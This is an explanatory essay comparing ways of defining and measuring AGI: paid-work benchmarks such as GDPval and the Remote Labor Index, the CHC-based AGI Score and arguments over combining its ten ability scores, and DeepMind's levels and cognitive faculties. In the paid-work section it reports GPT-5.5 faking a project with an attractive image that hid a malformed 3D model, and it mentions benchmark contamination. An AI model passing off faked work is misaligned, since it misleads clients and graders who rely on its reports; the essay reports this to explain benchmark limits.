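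The Remote Labor Index shows the same effect on a small scale. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth. With so few completed projects, a single one can change the ranking.

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by total pay but gave each the same number of tasks, so the headline score weights all tasks equally. Weighting by pay best fits the words "economically valuable", but it would need a fixed base year. The price of work tends to fall once machines can do it cheaply, which would reduce the machines' share of total pay.

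### From tasks to jobs

The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* proposes asking whether AI can "hold down a job". Holding down a job takes more than doing a series of tasks, since a worker also has to find out what needs doing, deal with other people and remember what happened last month. GDPval leaves out communication between people, proprietary software and work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that involves a client or a team. Both benchmarks give the system all the information it needs at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend more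 of their time delegating work and checking it.

Neither benchmark includes manual work. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, so a perfect system without a body could do at most 14 of them, or 64%. The security guard, the tour guide and the retail salesperson also have to be physically present. Excluding them leaves 11 jobs, exactly half, so whether the system can do "most" jobs depends on how these three are classified.

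An average can also hide rare but serious errors. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losses on GDPval to be catastrophic, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so just under 2% of all its work was catastrophic. At seven hours a task, a full-time employee with the same record would make such a mistake about once every ten weeks. The researchers did not check the professionals' work for similar errors, so the figure has no human baseline.

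More recent models also leave a good deal of work unfinished. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks from professional work in 55 sub-industries. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% of them but scored 73.1%, which suggests it often did much of a task without completing it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, 45.9%. AGI Society quotes a higher OpenAI figure of 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, possibly from a different version or harness.

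Checking the work costs money too. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it is not good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5, these averaged about 4.5 minutes, 109 minutes, 39% and 404 minutes:

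4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a professional, but only 1.12 times as fast once review and repairs were included. Costs fell by a similar factor, 1.18. Trying a model saves time only if its win rate, *w*, is greater than (*M* + *R*) / *H*, where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time spent on review and *H* is the time a professional takes to do the task. Here that threshold is about 28%, so GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed people down. The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which could wipe out the savings.

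For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much cheaper the full set of projects would be if a client always used the cheapest method that works. This figure excludes the cost of failed attempts. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the $633 the average freelancer charged. The $950 is an upper limit, because most runs should finish within the budget and a sensible client would not give the system projects it is likely to fail.

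### Economic value and intelligence

A more basic objection is that economic value does not measure intelligence. The iPhone is not intelligent, yet it has earned Apple far more than $100 billion, the profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used as a threshold for AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They measure abilities that well-educated people often have, leave out specialised know-how that earns money, and do not claim that their measure predicts automation. Hendrycks is also a senior author of the Remote Labor Index, so he evidently considers both cognitive ability and automation worth measuring.

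The iPhone is a good argument against defining AGI by profit but a weaker one against the employment test. Nilsson counted jobs done rather than money made, and an iPhone cannot do anyone's job. Dishwashing machines are a better counterexample, from his own list, because they took over much of the work of human dishwashers without any intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what the worker did. A machine can therefore replace a worker without having the worker's abilities. For the same reason, he warns, testing an AI system for human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be.

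One automated job is weak evidence of intelligence, but a single system that could do nearly every job would be stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues make this argument with the pocket calculator, which put human calculators out of work but left those people able to retrain for jobs it could not do. An AI that could do all current remote work, and whose makers had not fitted it to the test projects, would probably have enough general skill to take on new jobs as they appeared. That is not plausible for a collection of specialised programs, so a definition based on work needs to specify that a single system does it all.

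Supporters of work-based measures can also reply that society needs to know how machines will affect employment, whether or not the machines are intelligent. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, also writing for the OECD, calls human ability tests "fundamentally mismatched" with the question of whether AI can replace people, because psychologists developed them to study differences between people and predict how well each would learn or perform. Burnell and colleagues, whose own framework is cognitive, agree that such tests cannot replace trials on real work, and cite both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as ways to predict economic effects.

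Another argument for paid work, that it is hard to game because a client either accepts the result or does not, is only partly true. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private, but the 220 GDPval tasks behind the headline results are public. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed, so a model with web access may be able to look up what the professional had to forecast.

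A system can also fake the work itself, so paid work is hard to game only as long as skilled people inspect it. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file to catch this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save money, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. The center says this is because AI judges are still poor at operating professional software.

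## The AGI Score: a list of abilities taken from human intelligence tests

Work-based tests show what a system is useful for, but only indirectly which mental abilities it has. Textbooks and explainers tend to describe general intelligence with a short list of abilities, typically reasoning, knowledge, planning, learning and language. TechTarget's *Artificial general intelligence: So close yet so far?*, an explainer for business readers, gives three characteristics: reasoning, generalisation and adaptability.

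Such a list helps a newcomer picture what researchers are aiming at, but judges could not use it to decide whether a particular system is AGI. TechTarget's list includes reasoning and planning "at human levels" without naming a task, a pass mark or a group of humans for comparison. Generalisation and adaptability overlap because both involve coping with unfamiliar situations. The choice of items is also hard to defend, since the three characteristics leave out memory, which the same article later counts among the obstacles to AGI.

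In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a much longer list, with tasks and pass marks. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and they score a system from 0 to 100% on ten abilities. They adapted these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists use to design and interpret intelligence tests. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author.

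### How test scores become a list of abilities

CHC theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its list of abilities comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in test scores.

Researchers give the same large set of tests to many people and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Nearly all the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. For example, people with a large vocabulary usually know a lot of general facts, but they may be only slightly better than average at mentally rotating shapes.

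Factor analysis accounts for these patterns with a few unobserved quantities called factors. In the simplest case there is one factor, *F*, and a person's score on test *i*, measured from the average in standard units, is

*z*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ × *F* + *u*ᵢ,

where the loading *λ*ᵢ shows how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *u*ᵢ covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If two tests have nothing in common except this factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. With a loading of 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.7 for general facts, it should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers look for the set of factors and loadings whose predicted correlations come closest to the real ones.

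The factors usually correlate with one another too, so researchers can analyse them in the same way and arrive at a hierarchy. CHC theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as reading speed or memory for paired items. Broad abilities, such as visual processing, are above them, and the general factor, *g*, is at the top. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) states that nearly all major IQ tests have followed this scheme over the past three decades.

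### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues use the two lower levels and leave out *g*. Each of their ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower ones. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
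| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, writing, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, understanding other minds, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
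| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, simple sums, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 58%, a figure that still circulates. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is 30 points. Twelve of those points come from working memory, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored almost nothing because it handled only text. Most of the rest come from reasoning and mathematics.

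The test items are often simple. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she likely to know about the mould? She isn't, because she can't see inside the can, but to answer correctly a system has to separate what it knows from what Mary knows. This item tests theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs. Theory of mind is worth 2 points, and to earn them a system has to match or beat the human scores on two published sets of such questions, which are 87.5% and 85.4%.

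In one test of memory storage, the tester introduces several fictional people, each with a name, age, occupation and hobby. After the AI has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester asks it which of them is the botanist.

The scoring rules are coarse. Science is worth 2 points, and a system gets both for top marks in any two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, the university-level exams that some American pupils take at school. A system that knows no chemistry can therefore still get full marks for science. To test how well a system finds rules, testers use Raven's matrices, puzzles where the player picks the shape that completes a pattern. A result below the human median earns 0 points, one from the median up to the 90th percentile earns 1, and one at or above the 90th earns 2. Testers score versions in words and in pictures separately, and GPT-5 got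 2 of the 4 available points.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to work out a system's AGI Score by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They describe tasks and give examples. They also name existing datasets for many tasks, but usually treat a pass on one as necessary rather than sufficient, because a dataset covers only part of the task. This approach should help the definition outlast any particular benchmark, but two careful graders could arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that readers can judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable.

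The "well-educated adult" is a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. Several speed and fluency tests require only typical performance for a well-educated adult, but the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better of those who take it, and full marks on Raven's matrices require a score at the 90th percentile. Few people would meet all of these standards. The authors say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, not simply someone with a degree.

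### Why memory storage scored zero

Both models scored 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, although each can recite facts about thousands of subjects. Those facts entered the network during training, and later conversations don't change the network. The model can use what a user tells it only while that text is in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once. The rules require testers to switch off external tools and ask their questions in a new session, where that text is gone, so a model with a fixed network has nowhere to store the botanist's name.

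A zero here means that the models lacked long-term memory altogether. "A Definition of AGI" compares this to amnesia and calls it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. The paper suggests that an AI could gain long-term memory through a module that keeps adjusting the network in response to new experiences. It also argues that long context windows and web search hide the weakness without fixing it.

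The result depends on what counts as part of the system. A chatbot that saves notes about its user in a file, and reads them at the start of each session, could probably name the botanist. The rules forbid external tools, such as internet search, but do not settle whether the notes are an external tool or part of the product, and up to 10 points could depend on the answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of how well different AGI definitions can settle disputes, lists memory conditions among several choices that CHC theory leaves to the tester.

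In August 2026 the project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and does not show how far GPT-6 Astra or its rivals are from AGI. Fourati's paper includes a curve labelled "GPT-6?", which shows GPT-5's scores with a hypothetical 30% for memory storage. He also examined Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models, but used their scores on 17 existing benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results are not comparable with the AGI Score. When they published their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

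### Turning ten scores into one

The AGI Score is a sum of ten equally weighted parts, which is the same as the arithmetic mean of the ten abilities when each is a percentage. For GPT-5:

(9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 100 = 57%.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. One zero makes the whole product zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 0%, the same as its minimum. If a later model stored memories half as well as the standard requires and was otherwise identical, the verdicts would change by very different amounts:

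| Memory storage (out of 10) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as measured | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 62% | 57% | 30% |

With the arithmetic mean, acquiring a memory matters no more than an equal improvement in hearing. The geometric mean gives memory too much weight. It jumps from 0 to 49% when the model gains a single point, and it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, although GPT-5 is plainly more capable. The minimum depends only on the worst ability, so once memory storage reaches 5, it stays at 30% until speed improves.

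Fourati objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths offset weaknesses. He thinks general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", an adequate level of every essential ability. He draws on psychology, where poor working memory or slow processing can hold back a person's reasoning, and on engineering, where the weakest component often limits the whole machine.

His alternative uses the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent *p*:

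AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula itself breaks down, but the values on either side converge on the geometric mean, so Fourati uses that. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as *p* falls without limit the result approaches the minimum.

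Instead of picking one exponent, he calculates the mean for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ AGIₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

A system with ten equal scores would have a flat curve and lose nothing. GPT-5's curve falls steeply. Fourati started from the earlier total of 58% and reported these values:

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
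|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

A geometric mean that includes a zero is normally zero. The one in the middle is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean depends heavily on this choice. It would be about 31% with a floor of one thousandth and about 8% with one billionth, although no test of GPT-5's memory could distinguish between the three floors. The coherence score is less sensitive, and would be about 22% instead of 24% if the zeros were kept.

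The range from −1 to 1 is also a choice. Fourati defends it as a compromise between rules that hide a total failure and those that reflect only that failure. As outside support, he notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence because a benchmark score depends on how hard its makers chose to make the test. An easier set of puzzles would have produced scores closer to the arithmetic mean.

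Fourati considers even 24% too generous, since each of the ten scores is a sum that may hide a failure. When he applies the weighted geometric mean within each ability as well, GPT-5's reasoning drops from 70% to 19% and its hearing from 60% to about 1%. This strictness is hard to defend, because the same formula would give a person with otherwise perfect hearing who could not keep a beat 25% for hearing. There is a strong case for letting poor memory limit a combined score, since many other tasks depend on memory, but only a weak case for treating rhythm the same way.

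Hendrycks and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They compare a mind to an engine and write that it is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components", which is an argument against adding up the scores. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They weight the abilities equally on the grounds that nobody knows how much each one matters in a machine. That is a fair reason for equal treatment, but it does not favour a sum over any other rule that treats the abilities equally.

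A system with full marks on every ability scores 100% by the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and Fourati's measure. There is no other way to reach 100%, because no ability can earn more than 10 points, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a missing memory. If AGI means 100%, the rule for combining scores affects only how close a system appears to be. If a company or a government set the threshold at, say, 90%, the rule would affect the verdict, because the arithmetic mean would then admit the amnesiac system the authors warn about.

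### Do human abilities exist in machines?

Factor analysis groups human tests by how people's scores vary, and machines' scores may vary in other ways. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues give it the same 10% weight as the other abilities because, they say, this need not hold for AI. GPT-5's profile supports their caution. An adult who had mastered calculus but could not remember anything from the day before would probably have a brain injury, but this combination was normal for language models of GPT-5's generation.

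Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If every adult could recall what they ate for breakfast, they would all get the same score on a test of it, and the scores would correlate with nothing. Intelligence tests therefore mainly measure what some people do better than others. A machine may well lack an ability so ordinary that psychologists never needed to measure it, and a list based on their tests could leave that ability out.

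Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that models that do well in one area tend to do well in others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the study for a link between many AI abilities and the amount of computing used in training. That link could explain a general factor without anything like human general intelligence. Larger models have usually seen more text about everything, which could improve their results in every area, much as more years of schooling help pupils in every subject. In their subtitle, Ilić and Gignac ask whether the results indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement".

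The evidence for distinct abilities beneath a general factor is weaker. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what can be concluded from AI test results, cites an analysis that found a strong general factor but four narrower factors with no clear interpretation. It also describes preliminary work in which the factor structure changed within the period studied, though that work used only four benchmarks, too few to confirm a second factor. If the structure changes as new models appear, it is a poor basis for a permanent list of machine abilities.

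These correlations are also compatible with very jagged profiles. They compare models with one another, so they show that a model that beats its rivals at mathematics probably beats them at reading too, but not that any model is equally good at both. And because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for memory storage, comparing the two cannot show which other abilities correlate with it.

The same test item can also measure different things in a person and a machine. "How many r's are in 'raspberry'?" tests a child's ability to decode words. A language model takes in text as word fragments, not letters, so a wrong answer may reflect how its makers split the text. Repeating a string of words strains a person's working memory, but a model can look back at the words in its context window. Even GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes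 that the research validating these tests on people cannot show whether the adapted items measure the same property in machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues address this for one ability, producing images. They acknowledge that an AI computes an image directly, whereas a person imagines a simple picture and needs tools to produce a complicated one. They keep the task as a proxy for turning abstract ideas into something new that others can see. They give no such argument for most of the other items.

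A more modest use of CHC theory avoids many of these difficulties. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that the theory can organise the content of a test, so that it does not consist entirely of one familiar kind of task, without assuming that machines share the human pattern of correlations. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to using it this way by giving all ten abilities equal weight and leaving out *g*. The theory's long record of research on people then supports the list as a broad sample of what human minds do, but no longer supports the total. Whether a high AGI Score predicts anything else about a machine remains to be tested.

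Using an established theory also has a practical advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with taking its list from a source that its proponents cannot rewrite. An author who dropped memory from the AGI Score would have to explain the departure from CHC theory, whereas an AI company can change its own definition of AGI without having to justify the change to anyone. The same paper notes that the definition does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted, so a machine that never started anything on its own could score 100%.

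### The choice of abilities and weights

Psychologists disagree about CHC theory. It combines Carroll's model, which has a general factor (*g*) at the top, with the work of Cattell and Horn, but Horn did not accept that *g* was a real ability. The bibliography of the AGI Score paper includes two critiques from 2019, Canivez and Youngstrom's *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* and Wasserman's *Deconstructing CHC*. The dispute over *g* has little effect on the AGI Score, which does not use it, but the score depends directly on how the theory divides intelligence into broad abilities.

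Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, count memory storage and memory retrieval as two abilities, each worth 10 points. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), another proposal for scoring AGI, also separates them but notes that CHC theory has treated them as one broad factor. If they were counted as one ability, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 for memory, and its average over the resulting nine abilities would rise 4 points to 61% without any improvement in the model.

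*From Checklists to Clusters* also gives an example of unequal weights, based on how closely each ability relates to *g* in people and how much other abilities depend on it. Reasoning counts for 14%, knowledge and mathematics for 13% each, working memory for 12%, reading and writing together for 12%, vision and hearing for 8% each, memory storage and retrieval for 7% each, and speed for 6%. These weights would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to 30%. They favour language models because they give more weight to the abilities that text teaches best. The paper calls the weights illustrative and recommends that laboratories also report the equal-weight score and how much the result changes with different weights.

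The weight given to speed is the easiest to question. Simple reaction time, choice reaction time and the speed of moving a mouse pointer are worth a point each. Adaptation is also worth only 1 point, although many people would consider it central to intelligence. Testers measure it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which GPT-5 scored 0. The player has to work out a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and then notice when the rule changes without warning.

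Unlike a person's speed, a model's speed also depends on the hardware it runs on. The same network would answer sooner on faster chips and could gain points without thinking any better. GPT-5 lost points partly because its "thinking" mode is slow, and the rules count that time even when it produces a better answer. Several speed tests also use pictures or sounds, so a model with slow vision loses points for speed as well as for visual processing. Without the speed category, GPT-5 would have 54 points out of 90, or 60%.

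The paper's general reply is that it chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. The second digit of an AGI Score therefore carries little information, since the alternatives above put GPT-5 anywhere from 57% to 64%, before counting any disagreement between graders.

The list also excludes bodily skills and has no separate category for social ability, which Google DeepMind's 2026 framework treats as a distinct faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that social skills appear throughout their test, with empathy under common sense, reading facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. But a system with poor social skills would then lose a few points in several places, and the ten scores would not show that these losses had a common cause.

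The examples are all in English, and many assume an American education. They include spotting typing errors, counting the letter t in "tennessee" and recognising "White Christmas" from its first few words. A well-educated adult in Jakarta might fail some of them, and so might a capable model trained mostly on Indonesian. For now, the score measures the versatility of a well-educated English speaker. "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges this limitation and suggests adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

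Any test that uses public material risks contamination, which means that the test questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. The authors write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on data very similar to the test. They recommend rewording the questions or substituting similar ones, and they keep their own two sets of Raven's matrices private. Many of the pass marks nevertheless refer to public datasets, such as 95% on GSM8K, a well-known collection of arithmetic problems. These passes are subject to checks for memorisation and robustness, but the grader decides how far a score can fall on reworded questions before a pass no longer counts.

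## DeepMind's levels of AGI and its ten cognitive faculties

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%. Researchers at Google DeepMind have paid more attention to progress towards AGI. In 2023 they proposed a scale of levels, and in March 2026 a list of ten cognitive faculties on which to compare machines with people. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers.

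### Nine definitions and six principles

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI or something close to it and found three of little use for measurement. The Turing test often shows only how easy people are to fool, and chatbots already pass some versions of it. Searle's "strong AI" requires a program to have a mind, and scientists have no agreed way to detect one. Gubrud's definition mentions the brain's complexity and speed, but language models have succeeded without learning as people do.

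Four of the accounts concern tasks. Legg and Goertzel's version, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, does not specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's Charter uses economic value as its measure, but some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked the long, realistic task but worried about having a machine pursue only profit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Passing all five would not establish that a system was general, though failing some might rule it out.

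The roboticist Murray Shanahan defined AGI mainly by its ability to learn, as an AI that is not specialised and can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 already qualified because of the range of tasks they could attempt. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can attempt any sum but often gets the answer wrong does not yet perform well enough to qualify.

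They drew six principles from this review:

1. Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, a property called ecological validity.
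6. Define stages along the path instead of a single endpoint.

Under the fourth principle, whether a system counts as AGI does not depend on its effects on employment. A system that could diagnose patients would get credit for that ability even where the law barred it from practising. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both fit this principle, since they test AI systems on paid work without requiring them to have replaced any workers.

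### A grid of performance and generality

The levels form a grid. Each row sets a standard of performance, and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples are Morris and colleagues' own, and they called the placements approximate:

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
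| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
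| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, a machine is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In 2023 Morris and colleagues classed chatbots as "Emerging AGI" because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

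The grid is useful partly because it can place rival definitions at different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI is level 1, while Legg's, Shanahan's and Suleyman's are roughly level 2. Morris and colleagues put the Charter's definition at level 4, which is harder to justify, because outperforming "humans" at most paid work need not mean outperforming 99% of skilled humans.

"Levels of AGI" also applies its own standard inconsistently. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but most people can't draw well, and the rule for level 3 requires a comparison with those who can. The paper adds that DALL-E 2's performance in practice might be only Competent, since few users knew how to write prompts that got the best out of it.

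### Autonomy on a separate scale

The Charter makes high autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues instead put autonomy on its own scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI acts alone. At level 1 the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At level 3 the person and the AI collaborate as equals, and at level 4 the AI leads while people give guidance or do parts of the job.

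Greater ability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it. For example, someone learning to drive may still need a car that doesn't drive itself, even when self-driving cars can go everywhere. On this view, an AI that only answered questions could be AGI. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable at about the Exceptional level, but developers have let agents work alone before reaching it. Agents on the Remote Labor Index did so for up to 24 hours and still failed most of their projects. This supports rating autonomy separately from ability, since the time a system works unsupervised is a poor measure of the quality of its work.

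### What the levels left open

Researchers cannot yet use the grid to rate a system definitively, because Morris and colleagues did not name the tasks. They thought choosing them was too complex for one group and wanted several organisations and disciplines to take part. They also left open what share of the tasks a system must pass and whether any, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

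Morris and colleagues' remarks differ on what share of tasks a system must do well enough to reach a level. Suppose that a benchmark has 200 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 120. The grid requires this on "most" tasks, so the system is a Competent AGI. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and 60% is not very high. They also write that a critic can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. The other 80 tasks could provide plenty of such evidence.

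*Levels of AGI* proposes a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks. The new tasks would make it harder to train a model for the test, but a system that hasn't changed could also lose its rating.

### The ten faculties

The 2026 framework supplies a list of what to test, although still not the tests. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which draw on several of the others at once:

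| Faculty | What it is | One ability it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the senses | Recognising who is speaking |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Controlling a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information | Remembering to buy milk once in the shop |
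| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for some observations |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Estimating the chance that an answer is right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Designing a scientific experiment |
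| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding and responding to others | Working out what another person believes |

CHC theory comes from factor analysis of the correlations among test scores. Burnell and colleagues also used laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. These methods can reveal abilities that factor analysis misses because nearly everyone has them. Some people with amnesia, for instance, can learn a practical skill but cannot retain new facts, which is evidence that the two kinds of learning are separate.

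The list is a hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. They also expect to revise the list, because machines have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

The framework separates what a system can do from its propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately. They therefore count deception and persuasion as social skills, although they note that both could be harmful. A model trained never to mislead anyone might do badly on a test of deception, and the tester would have to find out whether it was unable or unwilling to deceive.

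### From tests to a profile

The protocol has three stages. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions the system's developers have not seen. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues sketch profiles for three imaginary systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle in some real situations. The second is above the median on all ten and should do well in many. The third is at the 99th percentile on all ten. In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten would still beat it on each faculty, or up to 100 in all if they were different people each time. The caption to this profile's figure describes a stronger system,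 one that beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile as a standard because a single top score is hard to estimate reliably.

They do not call any of the three AGI. A system that scored below people on even one faculty would lack human generality, but one at the 99th percentile on all ten would still need "further scrutiny", because no sample of tasks contains everything people can do. It is therefore easier to use the framework to show that a system is not AGI than to show that it is.

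The ten results are kept separate to show where a system is weak, which a total would hide. Combining scores within a faculty can still hide weaknesses, however. Perception, for example, includes both sight and hearing. Suppose the median score among people is 70% for sight, 70% for hearing, and 70% for the average of the two. A system that scores 100% for hearing and 40% for sight also averages 70%, so its perception looks ordinary although its sight is poor.

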